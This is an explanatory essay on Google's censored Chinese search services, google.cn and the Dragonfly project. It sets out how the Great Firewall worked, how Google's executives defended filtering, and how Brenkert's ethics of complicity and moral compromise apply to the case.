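# Google's censored search in China and the "better us than them" argument

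## Google's two censored search services and the ideas needed to judge them

Google has twice built a search engine for mainland China that hid results the Chinese government objected to. The first, google.cn, ran from January 2006 to March 2010. The second, an internal project code-named Dragonfly, became public in 2018 and never launched. Both times, Google argued that Chinese users would be better off with a filtered Google than with the alternatives alone. This is a "better us than them" argument, which holds that taking part in something harmful is justified because those who would otherwise do it, or do it alone, would do it worse. Some developers of artificial intelligence now give a similar reason for racing one another. Judging the argument in Google's case requires an understanding of how the Chinese internet worked, which is easy to get wrong, and a few ideas from moral philosophy.

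### Searching from behind the Great Firewall

Google launched a Chinese-language version of its search page in September 2000. The servers were abroad and the company had no staff in China, so the Chinese government had no legal authority over it. But the government controlled the country's connections to the rest of the internet. Human Rights Watch's *Race to the Bottom*, a 2006 report on internet companies in China, explains that every request for a foreign page passed through one of nine state-licensed carriers. Administrators loaded thousands of web addresses and keywords into the carriers' routers, the devices that pass data between networks. This filtering system is called the Great Firewall.

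A router first checked the requested site against a list of banned sites. If the site was not listed, the router checked the words in the page's address against a list of banned terms. Thompson (2006), in *Google's China Problem (and China's Google Problem)*, a magazine report from Beijing and Shanghai, gives two examples: "falun", from the outlawed spiritual movement Falun Gong, and "198964", a code for the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre. If the router found a match, it blocked the request, and the user saw an error message that could have come from any failed connection.

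Someone in Shanghai who searched Google.com for "human rights in China" could get a list that included Human Rights in China, a New York organisation whose website was banned. The user could see that the page existed but could not open it. Google removed nothing from these results. China's own network did the filtering, independently of the company, as the OpenNet Initiative, a research group that tested such systems, pointed out. Google News was a partial exception. From September 2004, its Chinese edition left out headlines from sources that the Firewall blocked, because the links would not have worked and because Google feared that showing them would get the whole news service blocked.

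The Firewall also slowed foreign sites that were not banned. A search for a forbidden term could cut the user off from Google for several minutes. Google estimated that it was unreachable about 10 percent of the time, while Thompson estimated about 15 percent. Baidu, the Chinese search engine that became Google's main rival, kept its servers inside the country and had none of these problems. Users could get around the Firewall with a proxy server, a computer abroad that fetches pages for them, but few did. In a 2005 survey by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, 71.2 percent of internet users said they never used one, though some may have been unwilling to admit that they did.

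In 2002 the partial censorship of Google briefly became complete. Harvard researchers recorded this as it happened in the Berkman Center for Internet & Society's *Replacement of Google with Alternative Search Systems in China* (2002). From 29 August they could not reach Google at all from at least one point in China. From about 8 September, requests for google.com brought up other search pages, including one at Peking University. The researchers tested many other blocked sites and found none that redirected users this way.

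In Schrage (2006), *Testimony of Google Inc*, the company's head of communications later told Congress that Google could either hold to free speech and risk a long cut-off, or enter China and accept Chinese rules. Google declined to censor, and access was largely restored within about two weeks. Schrage called the refusal a good choice, but it is weak evidence that refusing works, because Google never learned why the block began or ended. Sergey Brin, the company's co-founder, suspected that a competitor had instigated the block and credited popular demand with lifting it. Baidu denied any involvement.

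By 11 September Google's home page was loading normally again, but in parts of China a search for "jiang zemin", the name of the country's leader, could break the user's internet connection. Zittrain and Edelman, in *Empirical Analysis of Internet Filtering in China*, report that the filtering became much more sophisticated that month. The authorities could now block particular searches without blocking the whole site, and they had not needed Google's help to do it.

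### The licence and the blocklist

A company that moved its servers into China no longer had to reach Chinese users through the Firewall, but it came under Chinese law. The State Council's *Internet Information Service Management Measures* (2000) required a permit for any commercial internet information service and made providers guarantee that their content was lawful. The Measures banned nine kinds of content in very broad terms, including harm to "national honour and interests" and rumours that disturbed social order. A provider that found such material on its site had to remove it, keep the records and report it to the state. Providers that carried it could lose their permits and, in serious cases, be prosecuted.

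Foreign companies usually took a minority stake in a joint venture or supplied technology to a Chinese partner. China Daily's *Google.cn operating with no licence* (2006) cites press reports that google.cn was using the licence of Ganji.com, a Chinese information site, and that the ministry in charge was investigating. Google replied that the arrangement was legal. Thompson and Human Rights Watch both say Google obtained a licence in December 2005, which may be the same arrangement. Search Engine Land later reported that Google had received preliminary approval for its own licence. Regardless of who held the licence, Google could offer a slow service censored by the state or a fast one censored by Google.

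The law did not say which pages to remove. Thompson found that American firms tended to arrive expecting an official list of banned sites and words, but there was none. Officials met the largest internet companies every week to warn them about upcoming topics. Otherwise the companies had to guess, and they could expect an angry call or a visit from the police if they guessed wrong. Frightened executives therefore blocked more than they had to.

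To reduce some of the guessing, Google's engineers set up a computer inside China and programmed it to try foreign websites one after another. If the Firewall blocked a site, Google added it to its blocklist.

google.cn then de-listed those sites, which means that it left them out of its results whatever the user typed. nart (2006), in *Google.cn Filtering*, a post on the OpenNet Initiative's website, tested the service as it opened. Human Rights Watch's site had gone, and so had the BBC's news pages and every free home page on geocities.com. The filter could also be quite fine: it dropped epochtimes.com and any address containing that name followed by a slash, but kept epochtimes.com.ua. Where it had removed results, google.cn displayed a notice that the list was incomplete under Chinese law, without saying what was missing.

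Because Google had copied the Firewall's choices of what to block, google.cn probably cut off access to few pages that users could have opened before. But de-listing removed the titles and addresses from which users in China could learn that a banned page existed. The notice restored a little of that information. Human Rights Watch still saw a change in Google's role, saying that it "became the censor, not merely the victim".

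Dragonfly used the same method with better tools. The Intercept (2018), an American news site, revealed the project from confidential Google documents. They described a search app for Android phones that would drop sites blocked by the Firewall from the first page of results and return nothing for certain queries. A second article, The Intercept's *Inside Google's Effort to Develop a Censored Search Engine in China* (2018), explained how the engineers drew up the list of blocked sites. They took sample queries from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned, and used a tool called BeaconTower to check whether the Firewall blocked the sites that a Google search would return for them. They found thousands of banned sites.

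Two things had changed since 2006. The Firewall now blocked Google's ordinary search page for most people in China, so they no longer had a slow, unfiltered Google as an alternative to the censored one. Google also planned to run Dragonfly with a partner company. One person familiar with the project believed the partner could have added to the blocklist without Google's approval.

The main dates follow. The 2010 dates come from Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) and its March update. The last date comes from a hearing transcript that Senator Josh Hawley's office published in *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019).

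- September 2000: Google offers search in Chinese from servers abroad.
- August to September 2002: China blocks Google.com.
- Late January 2006: google.cn opens.
- 15 February 2006: Google testifies before Congress.
- 12 January 2010: Google announces that it will stop censoring google.cn.
- 22 March 2010: Google stops censoring and redirects users to its Hong Kong site.
- Spring 2017: work on Dragonfly begins.
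- 1 August 2018: The Intercept reveals Dragonfly.
- 16 July 2019: a Google vice president tells a Senate subcommittee that the company has terminated Dragonfly.

### The argument in general form

Without the search engines, "better us than them" has four premises:

1. The harm will happen whether or not we take part.
2. The rival who would do it in our place, or without us, would do it worse.
3. Our presence displaces the rival, so that what we do replaces some of what the rival would have done instead of adding to it.
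4. The good gained outweighs our part in the wrong.

The conclusion is that we may take part.

Most of this concerns the counterfactual, or what would have happened if Google had stayed out. The argument that the harm will happen anyway assumes high replaceability, meaning that if one company refuses, another will do the same thing. Chinese censorship would certainly have continued without Google, but that doesn't mean every harm google.cn did would have happened without it. Activists who searched for "Falun Gong" on google.cn at its launch got a first page made up entirely of sites hostile to the movement. Baidu could have served the same page, but without Google's name on it. Christopher Smith, the congressman who convened the 2006 hearing, complained to Thompson that such a page had "the imprimatur of Google" on it.

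Whether the rival is worse depends on which harms one counts. One search engine can hide more pages than another, or tell its users less about what it hides. A company can also do harm in ways other than censorship. According to Human Rights Watch, Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities user information on four government critics, whom the courts then convicted.

The size of the benefit depends on displacement, the premise that people most often leave unstated: the less censored service must draw users from the more censored one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival with the whole market hides ten relevant pages in every hundred and that we would hide five. If we win over a fifth of its users, the average falls from ten to nine. If our users come from somewhere else, the rival's users gain nothing. Schrage told Congress that withdrawal would "cede the terrain" to local portals, which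 assumes that Google could take users from them or at least keep users from switching to them. Yet nart noted that Google sent visitors from China to google.cn by default. At least some of its traffic will therefore have come from Google's own unfiltered page, and for those users a censored service replaced an uncensored one, however slow.

The weighing in the last premise is a moral judgment that measurement can't settle. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to censor on a government's behalf can accept every claim about rivals and displacement and still reject the conclusion. For those who judge only by outcomes, the conclusion follows almost automatically once the facts are established.

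The "better us than them" argument is often made alongside a weaker claim, that some service is better than none. ABC News' *Google Defends Censorship of Web Sites* (2006) summarises the company's defence in nearly those words. The weaker claim does not depend on what rivals do. A village is better off with a pharmacy that stocks half the usual medicines than with no pharmacy, whether or not there are other sellers. "Better us than them" is more like a pharmacist selling a dangerous drug because a nearby dealer sells a stronger version. The benefit of the half-stocked pharmacy is easy to show, but it does not excuse selling the drug. People in China in 2006 also had Baidu and, when it was accessible, Google.com, so they did not face a choice between google.cn and nothing.

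### Complicity, dirty hands and moral remainder

Complicity means contributing to a wrong committed mainly by someone else. A man who lends his van to a friend, knowing that the friend will use it to empty a neighbour's house, is complicit in the burglary. Most people would say so even if the friend could easily have hired a van, which is one reason why being replaceable does not settle whether someone is complicit. Complicity can also vary in degree. Human Rights Watch called Yahoo, Microsoft, Google and Skype all complicit in Chinese censorship or surveillance, but "to widely varying degrees".

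A person has dirty hands when they do the best thing available, all things considered, and still do wrong. An example might be a manager who fires a blameless employee because the firm's largest client insists on it, and so saves forty other jobs. The political theorist Michael Walzer named the idea in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* describes it as a paradox because the act as a whole is both right and wrong to do, rather than right in one respect and wrong in another. Some philosophers think this is confused. Kai Nielsen held that choosing the lesser of two evils is simply right, and that feeling guilty about it does not make a person guilty. Absolutists, who hold that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences, answer that one should never do the forbidden act.

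Believers in dirty hands also disagree about how much must be at stake. One of Walzer's cases in 1973 was a decent politician who bribes a corrupt ward boss with school construction contracts to win votes. He later limited the idea to threats to a community's survival, which would exclude any case about a search engine.

The encyclopedia also discusses a case closer to Google's. Armed factions in refugee camps exploit the food and medicine that aid agencies bring, so the agencies help people in need but also sustain a conflict. Jennifer Rubenstein calls their hands "spattered" rather than dirty because the agencies do not intend harm. Google is harder to classify because the Chinese government was mainly responsible for the censorship, but Google's own engineers compiled the blocklist and deliberately removed the pages, so "spattered" seems too weak a description.

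Moral remainder is the guilt, regret or duty to make amends that is left after a justified choice has wronged someone. A woman who breaks a promise to help a friend move house because she is driving an injured stranger to hospital has chosen rightly, but she still owes the friend an apology and perhaps help on another day. Coady (2018), in *Notes to The Problem of Dirty Hands*, connects this duty to make up "somehow" for a rightly broken obligation with the philosopher W. D. Ross. Nair (2015), in *Moral dilemmas*, reports an argument that draws a stronger conclusion from such guilt. If guilt is fitting only when one ought to have acted otherwise, and in some hard cases it is fitting whatever one does, then some situations seem to offer no innocent option.

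On that view, a company could be right to enter China and still owe something for what it did there. In Google's case, the people it might owe include the users who got less complete results and the owners of the de-listed sites, whom Google did not notify.

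## Google's case for offering filtered search

Elliot Schrage, Google's head of communications, defended google.cn at the House hearing of 15 February 2006 but said that self-censorship conflicted deeply with the company's principles. Congressman Tom Lantos asked whether he was ashamed of what Google had done. Schrage replied, "I am not ashamed of it, and I am not proud of it," according to *The Internet in China* (2006), the House Committee on International Relations' official record of the hearing. He argued that Google would compromise its mission whatever it did, and that filtering would compromise it least.

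### The choice as Schrage described it

In his written statement, Schrage listed three commitments that Google had weighed: satisfying its users and thereby building a leading company, expanding access to information, and being "responsive to local conditions". The first two are reasons to be in China, while the third is on the list because of the censorship. Schrage thus presented adapting to Chinese law as one of Google's own commitments, rather than as an obstacle to getting information to people.

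He then reduced the decision to two options, staying out of China or operating there and filtering search results. The strongest argument for staying out, he said, was that Google should not be "actively complicit in imposing any limits on access to information". He did not try to refute this, but argued that staying out would harm Chinese users more than it seemed to.

Google.com failed about 10 percent of the time in China, and third-party measurements suggested that its pages took more than seven times as long to download as Baidu's. Image search worked about half the time, and Google News almost never. Schrage mainly blamed the Firewall and concluded that only servers inside the country could solve the problem. Baidu's share of the search market had risen from 2.5 percent in 2003 to 46 percent in 2005, while Google's had fallen below 30 percent. Schrage granted that Baidu had improved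 its service and advertised heavily, but thought the main cause was that people were tired of waiting for Google. He argued that if nothing changed, Google's share would shrink towards zero, and Chinese users would depend on search engines that "may lack Google's fundamental commitment to maximizing access to information".

The argument depends mostly on this forecast. Schrage was comparing google.cn with a Google.com that he expected hardly anyone in China to be using in a few years. A censored replacement looks like a poor substitute for the Google.com of early 2006, which was unfiltered and still worked about nine times out of ten in China.

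Schrage weighed this against the drawbacks of filtering. Google estimated that results would be missing from fewer than 2 percent of searches in China, because most people were looking for local news, businesses, weather or entertainment. By Schrage's figures, out of a thousand searches spread evenly over the day, about a hundred would fail on Google.com, while fewer than twenty would come back incomplete on google.cn.

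That comparison gives every search equal weight, though the incomplete ones would include the ones the censorship was meant to frustrate. Christopher Smith, who chaired the hearing, said the "handful" of sensitive searches were in many ways all important. He had typed "Tiananmen Square" into both services. Google.com returned pictures of the 1989 massacre, and google.cn returned pictures of people smiling in the square. Unlike a failed search, the google.cn results could misinform the user. When Smith asked whether half the truth was better than none, Schrage called it a very appropriate question and said he had no answer that day. The 2 percent figure doesn't answer the question either, because it measures how often users would see an incomplete page, not how badly the page would mislead them.

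Schrage's statement does not discuss a third option, which was to stay abroad and help people get past the Great Firewall. Peter Yuan Li, an engineer and Falun Gong practitioner, described software for doing this in a statement for the same hearing. He wrote that it already brought the uncensored Google to users in China, and that the sites it unblocked had received about 30 million hits a day in 2005. Li was asking for funding, however, and one person can generate many hits; his group's own web portal had about 10,000 users a day. Most Chinese internet users never used a proxy, so Schrage had some reason to think that only a local service would reach large numbers of them.

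### "Far more severely"

Andrew McLaughlin, Google's senior policy counsel, defended filtered search on the company's official blog in the week google.cn opened. He wrote in *Google in China* (2006) that filtering "clearly compromises our mission", but that failing to offer Google search at all to a fifth of the world's population "does so far more severely".

This is the weaker claim that some service is better than none, but China already had Google search. McLaughlin had addressed that difficulty two days earlier in a statement that ABC News quoted, where he compared filtering with providing no information "or a heavily degraded user experience that amounts to no information". His comparison depends on the phrase "amounts to no information", but a service that is slow and fails one time in ten still provides some information. Schrage's forecast is a better answer because it requires only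 that the service was deteriorating toward no service at all.

Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, told an audience at Davos that the company "actually did an evil scale" and found that not serving China at all was "worse evil", Computerworld reported. Taken literally, this implies that google.cn was also evil. Schmidt sounded more confident by April, when he said in China that the decision to comply was "absolutely the right one", according to *Google Defends Cooperation With China* (Sutherland, 2006).

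McLaughlin also thought that continued engagement was the best, and perhaps the only, way for Google to help bring full access to information to China. Schrage cited the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences survey, in which 63 percent of internet users believed that people would learn more about politics by going online. Smith doubted that anyone in China could answer such questions candidly. Even if the answers were candid, they concerned the internet as a whole, so they support the case for google.cn only if a filtered Google would add something to what people could already find online.

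### The safeguards and the promise to reconsider

Google attached three safeguards to google.cn. It would tell users when it had removed results, it would not host services such as Gmail or Blogger in China, and it would keep the unfiltered Chinese-language Google.com running.

Schrage presented the notice as Google's ordinary practice. In France, for instance, the company removed illegal pages from Google.fr after a court order or legal notice, and told users it had done so. He said such notices let users hold their legal systems accountable. The parallel is loose, because in China no court order named the pages and Google worked out for itself which ones to drop. Still, Schrage said no other company in China gave its users such a notice, and Google's critics at the hearing did not dispute that claim.

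Google's decision not to host Gmail and Blogger in China addressed a much more serious danger, since a government can demand any data that companies store on its territory. At the same hearing, a Yahoo executive explained why his company had handed over a journalist's details. Google would have no emails in China to hand over. This safeguard had the clearest effect of the three, though Schrage's wording left room for change. Early in his statement he said that Google would not keep such services on Chinese soil, but later he said that it would introduce them once it was comfortable that it could protect users.

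Google's argument depended most on keeping Google.com available. Schrage called it "crucial" that google.cn was an additional service. If people could still use the unfiltered Google.com as before, google.cn could hardly leave anyone with less access to information. But Google was sending Chinese visitors to google.cn by default, and it could promise only that Google itself would not shut down Google.com, since the Chinese government decided whether people in China could reach the site.

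Schrage also said that Google would watch conditions in China, including new laws and restrictions on its services, and would "not hesitate to reconsider" if it could not achieve its aims. He set no measure of success and no deadline, and Google would judge the results itself. The promise is still to the company's credit, because an argument based on consequences should be abandoned if those consequences don't follow, and Schrage accepted this publicly.

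### Pichai's version and the death of Wei Zexi

When Dragonfly came to light, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, at first said little about it. Six senators sent him specific questions, including which blacklist Google was using. In his reply of 31 August 2018, he left nine of the questions unanswered and wrote of "considering a variety of options", according to The Intercept (2018). Al Arabiya's *Google CEO Pichai* (2018) reports that he told lawmakers a censored search engine for China would bring "broad benefits", though it was unclear whether Google could launch one.

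He made his fullest public defence on 15 October, at an event held by WIRED magazine. *Google's CEO Says Tests of Censored Chinese Search Engine Turned Out Great* reports his claim that Google's tests had shown it could serve "well over 99 percent of the queries". In many areas, he said, it would provide better information than people in China could already get, and he gave a medical example: "Today people either get fake cancer treatments or they actually get useful information."

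Pichai's 99 percent and Schrage's 2 percent probably measure different things, so they don't show that the share of searches affected by filtering had halved. Schrage counted searches that would bring up a page with anything missing, while Pichai counted searches that Google could "serve". A search engine can serve a query while leaving out the banned sites, so Pichai's figure is compatible with much more filtering than Schrage's.

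Hiranand, in *Google CEO says China search engine would serve "99% of queries"*, took the cancer remark as a swipe at Baidu, which had faced a scandal over medical advertising. Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old student with a rare cancer, had searched Baidu for treatment, and the top result was a Beijing hospital belonging to the armed police. His family paid it 200,000 yuan, more than $30,000, for an immunotherapy that doctors described as still experimental, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu ordered to change how it operates by China's internet watchdog*. The family learned only later that the search result was an advertisement. Global Voices' *A Student's Death Exposes the Chaos of China's Medical System* (2016) explains that Baidu auctioned such positions and that a subcontractor, not the hospital itself, had provided the treatment. Wei died on 12 April 2016.

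On 9 May China's internet regulator found that the paid listings had influenced Wei's choice. It told Baidu to stop ranking results largely by how much advertisers paid, to label advertisements clearly, to limit them to 30 percent of a page and to drop medical institutions that lacked official approval. Baidu agreed, and set up a fund of one billion yuan for people harmed by misleading advertisements. *Chinese search giant's model 'misleading'* (2016) reports that Baidu had already removed 126 million paid results from 2,518 medical institutions. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, conceded that a focus on earnings growth had "squeezed" the company's values "out of shape" (Quartz, *Baidu's CEO says company values were "squeezed out of shape"*).

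The Wei case gave Pichai a documented example, which Schrage had lacked, of the rival serving users badly on a matter of life and death. But Baidu misled Wei for money, and the same state that censored political searches ordered it to stop, so the case does not show that Baidu was the worse censor. Pichai was also speaking more than two years after that order, yet he said "today" and offered no evidence that the reforms had failed. Like Baidu, Google earns most of its money from search advertising, so he needed a reason to think that its medical advertisements in China would have been less misleading.

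In the following weeks Pichai shifted his emphasis from the product to the principle behind it. On 1 November he called the project an "experiment", according to Caixin Global's *Google CEO Says China Search Engine Project Was 'Experiment'* (2018). On 11 December he told the House Judiciary Committee that Google had no plans to launch search in China, but he also spoke of a duty to "explore possibilities to give users access to information", UPI (2018) reported.

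### Which premises Google defended

The table sets both versions against the four premises of the "better us than them" argument.

| Premise | Google in 2006 | Pichai in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The harm will happen anyway | Stated: the market would grow "whether we are there or not" | Assumed |
| The rival would do it worse | Stated, but only as something that "may" be true | Stated for medical searches, assumed for censorship |
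| Our presence displaces the rival | Stated as a forecast: a fast google.cn would win users | Assumed |
| The good outweighs our part in the wrong | Stated as a judgment that Google might revise | Stated: Google is "always balancing a set of values" |

Schrage defended the first premise best. Congressman Donald Payne suggested that the American companies could refuse together, which would have solved the problem if each was censoring only because the others did. Schrage answered that the leading local company, clearly meaning Baidu, would tell the government "that is great because we will". His prediction was safe because Baidu was already complying.

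He offered little evidence for the second premise. He told the committee a good deal about Baidu's speed and market share but gave no figures on how much it censored. The only relevant difference he could point to was the notice to users.

He made two arguments about displacement. Google expected to win users with a better product, and it would also push local companies to improve, so that even people who stayed with Baidu would gain. Competition could well have made Baidu faster or more accurate, but it could not so easily have reduced Baidu's censorship, because a company that tried to attract users by censoring less risked losing its permit.

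By 2018 the third premise was in some ways easier to defend. China had blocked Google's main search page since 2010, according to Reuters' *Google has 'no plans' to launch Chinese search engine*, so most of Dragonfly's users would have come from Baidu and other Chinese services. But the block also removed the safeguard Schrage had called crucial, an open Google.com beside the filtered service. Pichai named privacy among the values Google was balancing, but on the WIRED stage he promised nothing as definite as keeping email off Chinese servers.

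Pichai also did not say what would make Google leave again. The company had withdrawn its first censored service in 2010, and anyone proposing a second might have been expected to explain what had improved since. The reasons he gave for looking at China again, that it was a "wonderful, innovative market" and had a fifth of the world's people, had already been true when Google left.

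## Wrong but permitted: Brenkert's account of moral compromise

Google's executives called google.cn a compromise but did not say what the company owed anyone for making it. The business ethicist George Brenkert tried to work that out in his 2009 journal article *Google, Human Rights, and Moral Compromise*. He concluded that Google was permitted to filter its search results in China, but that it was guilty of a moral violation when it did.

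Brenkert first asks whether filtering is wrong taken by itself, and then whether Google may do it after weighing everything else that matters. Many critics skipped the second question and concluded that because filtering is wrong, Google must not do it.

### How a private search engine becomes complicit

The critics appealed to the human right to freedom of expression and information, set out in Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Brenkert accepts that this right has limits. The United States government, for example, took down Iraqi documents that explained how to build an atomic bomb. But he counts China's political censorship as a violation, because a government that hides criticism of itself is only protecting its own power.

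Brenkert argues in the Google article that some human rights bind companies as well as governments, though he acknowledges in a later survey of the field, *Business Ethics and Human Rights*, that this is still in dispute. But he thinks the right to information requires less of companies than the critics assumed. It forbids blocking people from information they could otherwise get, but it does not oblige anyone to supply it. For example, a newspaper that turns down a story has not violated its readers' rights.

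Brenkert imagines a search engine called Open Source that advertises its openness while quietly dropping pages that criticise it. He calls this hypocrisy, and even censorship in a weak sense, because the company hides the pages to protect itself. But people can still find the pages through another search engine or by typing in their address, so Open Source has not violated users' right to information. A company would violate that right only if it had real power over people, as a firm that virtually runs a town might, or if it acted together with others who closed off the remaining routes to the pages.

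Google had no such power over people in China. If it had chosen on its own to remove the same pages while its rivals still listed them, it would have violated nobody's right. The state's involvement changes this, because China required all search engines and internet providers to filter. If one shopkeeper refuses to stock a newspaper, people can buy it next door, but if the police order every shop in town to refuse it, each shopkeeper who obeys helps keep it from everyone.

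Brenkert still needed a definition of complicity that covered this. Under a 2004 United Nations document, a company's assistance is complicity only if the abuses would probably have been smaller, or different, without it. That definition in effect makes "it will happen anyway" a complete defence, and Google could easily use it, since Chinese censorship would have gone on much the same without google.cn. Brenkert rejects the definition, as does the business ethicist Florian Wettstein, who holds in *The Duty to Protect* that an accomplice's contribution must be knowing and substantial, but that the abuse need not depend on it.

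The UN also has a category of direct complicity, but Brenkert thinks it covers only acts that would violate rights in themselves, such as helping to force people off their land. He therefore proposes a new category, obedient complicity, in which a business follows a government's laws or regulations in ways that support the government's own intentional and significant violations of human rights. He compares Google to a company that operated in South Africa under apartheid and followed the apartheid rules. Such a company could not use the law as an excuse, because it chose to operate there.

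On this account, filtering that would be innocent if Google did it on its own is wrong when a state orders it. The example of the shopkeepers makes this distinction more plausible. But Brenkert sometimes writes as if Google itself violated the right. Monge (2014), in *Institutionally Driven Moral Conflicts and Managerial Action*, questions that step because complicity usually means contributing to someone else's violation.

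Brenkert also considers business ethicist Michael Santoro's "fair share" theory, which says a company has a human-rights duty only if it can influence the government and survive retaliation. Brenkert rejects the theory because it would let a company take part in all sorts of harm and plead that it was too weak to change anything.

### What Google's defence left out

Brenkert treats Schrage's testimony to Congress as Google's official defence and makes four objections to it. The simplest is that Schrage did not discuss human rights, although Google was accused of violating one and companies such as Shell and Levi Strauss already discussed their conduct in those terms. Schrage came close to the subject when he mentioned complicity, but he answered that worry by citing the benefits to users.

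A more damaging objection is that the defence treats all information as equally valuable. Google claimed it could offer people in China more information even though it filtered some topics. Brenkert replies that more information about happy picnics on Tiananmen Square is not the same as a smaller amount that includes the massacre of 1989. Suppose one search engine returns ten thousand pages about the square, all about picnics and parades, and another returns five hundred, twenty of which describe the killings. The first returns more pages, but someone using it to find out what happened there in 1989 would not learn of the killings.

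The objection applies equally to Schrage's 2 percent and Pichai's 99 percent. The Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, published a similar argument about Google's possible return to China. On this argument, adding another search engine is no improvement if it shows people none of their country's more important history.

This is a good reply to Google, but not to every consequentialist, because a consequentialist can give a page about the massacre far more weight than a page about picnics. If Google had done that, it would have had to say how much more, and its case would have looked weaker.

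The other two objections are about consistency. If all that matters is giving people more information, google.cn served Google's values, and it is hard to see why Schrage said that self-censorship conflicted with them. Google's founders should also have had no doubts, yet Sergey Brin said openly that the company had compromised its principles. Business Ethics Blog's *Google on Google in China* (2006) admired him for thinking aloud and saw moral courage in it. Brenkert takes the unease as a sign that a purely consequentialist defence misses something.

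That is weak evidence, because a patient who agrees to lose a leg to survive will regret losing it without thinking the operation was wrong. Google's leaders could have regretted the harm done by filtering in the same way, and a company facing public criticism also has reasons to sound troubled. The objections about rights and the kind of information involved do not depend on how anyone at Google felt.

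### When a compromise becomes possible

Brenkert uses "moral compromise" to mean violating one of your own principles to honour others when you cannot honour them all. This differs from a bargain, which people often call a compromise, as when a buyer and a seller settle on a price between their two offers. In one of his examples, a prime minister commutes a criminal's sentence because a coalition partner demands it. If the partner left, the government would fall and the country's factions would turn to violence.

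Some philosophers think nobody should ever compromise a moral principle, and others think nobody ever needs to, because a properly stated principle already contains its exceptions. If a sign forbids parking only by day, a driver who parks there overnight hasn't broken the rule. On this view, the right to information might likewise contain an exception for companies in Google's position. Brenkert calls this gerrymandering. Rights protect people's many interests, and these can collide however carefully we describe them. When they do, he thinks it is more honest to say that one right gave way and that someone violated it.

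He does not want every broken principle to count as a compromise, so he describes four circumstances in which the question properly arises.

The first is factual uncertainty. Google did not know exactly what it had to filter, whether Chinese censorship would loosen or tighten, or how badly staying out would hurt it. This uncertainty made the choice hard, but it gave Google no more reason to enter than to stay out.

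Second, the decision must be too urgent to wait. Google had put off its decision for about three years after the disruptions of 2002 while Baidu took its users, and Brenkert finds it plausible that Google could delay no longer. But unlike the prime minister, who has to act before the government falls, Google faced a mostly commercial deadline, because waiting longer meant losing more market share.

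Moral complexity, the third circumstance, means that the agent has several responsibilities that it cannot meet together. Brenkert complains that ethicists often advise companies as if they had no competitors, which he likens to advising a boxer while forgetting about the opponent. In his account, Google had to keep the business going, obey the law where the law was not seriously unjust, protect its shareholders' investment, and provide jobs. If it opened an office in China and refused to filter, its staff there could face fines, harassment or prison. It also had its mission to inform people, including about AIDS and bird flu. Brenkert also counts the founders' wish to build the best search engine as a life project that deserves some weight.

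The last circumstance is vulnerability. If nobody could harm an agent for keeping to its principles, it would not need to compromise them. Google was vulnerable because competitors could take its users and the Chinese government could punish it. Brenkert adds that Google could expect little help from Western governments. The United States and the European Union had not complained loudly about Chinese filtering, and the congressional hearings had produced little beyond "moral venting".

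### The four criteria

These circumstances alone do not justify a moral compromise. Brenkert compares moral compromise to a dangerous door that all sorts of questionable people will try to push through once it is open. To keep most of them out, he sets four criteria: fairness, harm, integrity and mitigation.

On Brenkert's account, fairness requires that a compromise not put those who keep to the rules at a disadvantage, and that the rules not demand too much of someone thinking of breaking them. All of Google's competitors in China were filtering, so google.cn took no unfair advantage of them, and refusing would have put Google at a disadvantage. Brenkert also holds that morality does not ordinarily require anyone to do themselves serious and lasting damage. He cites the philosopher Richard De George, who argues that employees have a duty to blow the whistle only if they have good evidence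 of serious harm and good reason to think that going public will prevent it. Brenkert concludes that Google did not have to sacrifice itself for a refusal that would change nothing. He says he is assuming that staying out would have harmed the company significantly.

The harm criterion covers how serious the violation is, how far it spreads, how long it lasts, and whether anyone can lessen it. A threat to people's lives or identities is especially hard to justify. Google.cn did not directly threaten anyone's life, and people in China still had radio, newspapers and mobile phones. Brenkert also argues that Google joined in an existing harm without increasing it, and most of his case under this criterion depends on that claim.

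Brenkert thinks that people and companies can keep their integrity through a compromise if they make it openly, understand its moral weight, and preserve as much as they can of what they stand for. In his view, Google met these conditions, though its integrity was "sullied". He suggests treating "Don't be evil" as an ideal that the company might sometimes fall short of.

To satisfy the mitigation criterion, Google must first look for ways to avoid the compromise altogether, and then reduce the damage if it finds none. Brenkert gives it credit for the notice to users, the decision to keep email and blogs out of China, and the promise to monitor the situation, but he calls this at least partial compliance. He lists further steps:

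- Reaffirm that freedom of expression is central to its values.
- Work within the Chinese system, with leaders who favour looser censorship, to support the constitution's guarantee of free speech.
- Publish the terms it filters, everywhere that it filters.
- Say that the filtering is temporary and that it is looking for a way to end it.
- Name those at whose behest it filters.
- Give users information on how to get around the censorship.
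- Draw up a common code of conduct with other internet companies.

Google could easily have taken some of these steps, but it might have lost its licence for taking others. A government that closes companies for carrying banned material would be unlikely to let one publish an index of banned terms or teach its users to get past the Firewall. Brenkert does not say what Google should do if the government forbids the steps that would make its compromise acceptable.

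### The verdict and the guilt

Brenkert concludes that Google may filter the internet in China, even though doing so compromises its own values, infringes a human right and makes it guilty of a moral violation. If the conditions that justify the compromise change, Google must stop, even if that means leaving the country.

Brenkert thinks Google could rightly have stayed out of China, but that in doing so it would have acted as a moral saint, doing more than morality demands. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that filtering was the best decision Google could make, all things considered, since a saint should not be choosing the worse option. The most likely explanation is that his "all things" include Google's business interests, so filtering could be best overall even if staying out was morally better.

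In his conclusion, Brenkert also says that what Google did is permissible only so long as it takes steps to mitigate and reverse what it is doing. Google's record on this was poor. Human Rights Watch (2006) found that the companies had made little effort to resist the demand to censor, and urged them to comply only with documented, legally binding orders, and only after using every reasonable legal means to resist. In June 2008, Ronald Deibert, director of the Citizen Lab, an internet research group at the University of Toronto, told a US government commission on China that Google's transparency towards its users was poor and had not improved in two years (Deibert 2008). Someone could therefore accept Brenkert's whole argument and still conclude that Google had not met his terms.

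Brenkert has a practical reason for wanting the guilt to remain. If Google had done nothing wrong, it would owe nobody any adjustments and could "simply filter the Internet and get on with it". Because it is guilty, human rights groups have grounds for complaint that it cannot dismiss, and it has to keep looking for a way to stop. He worries that companies under pressure will come to treat what they do as normal.

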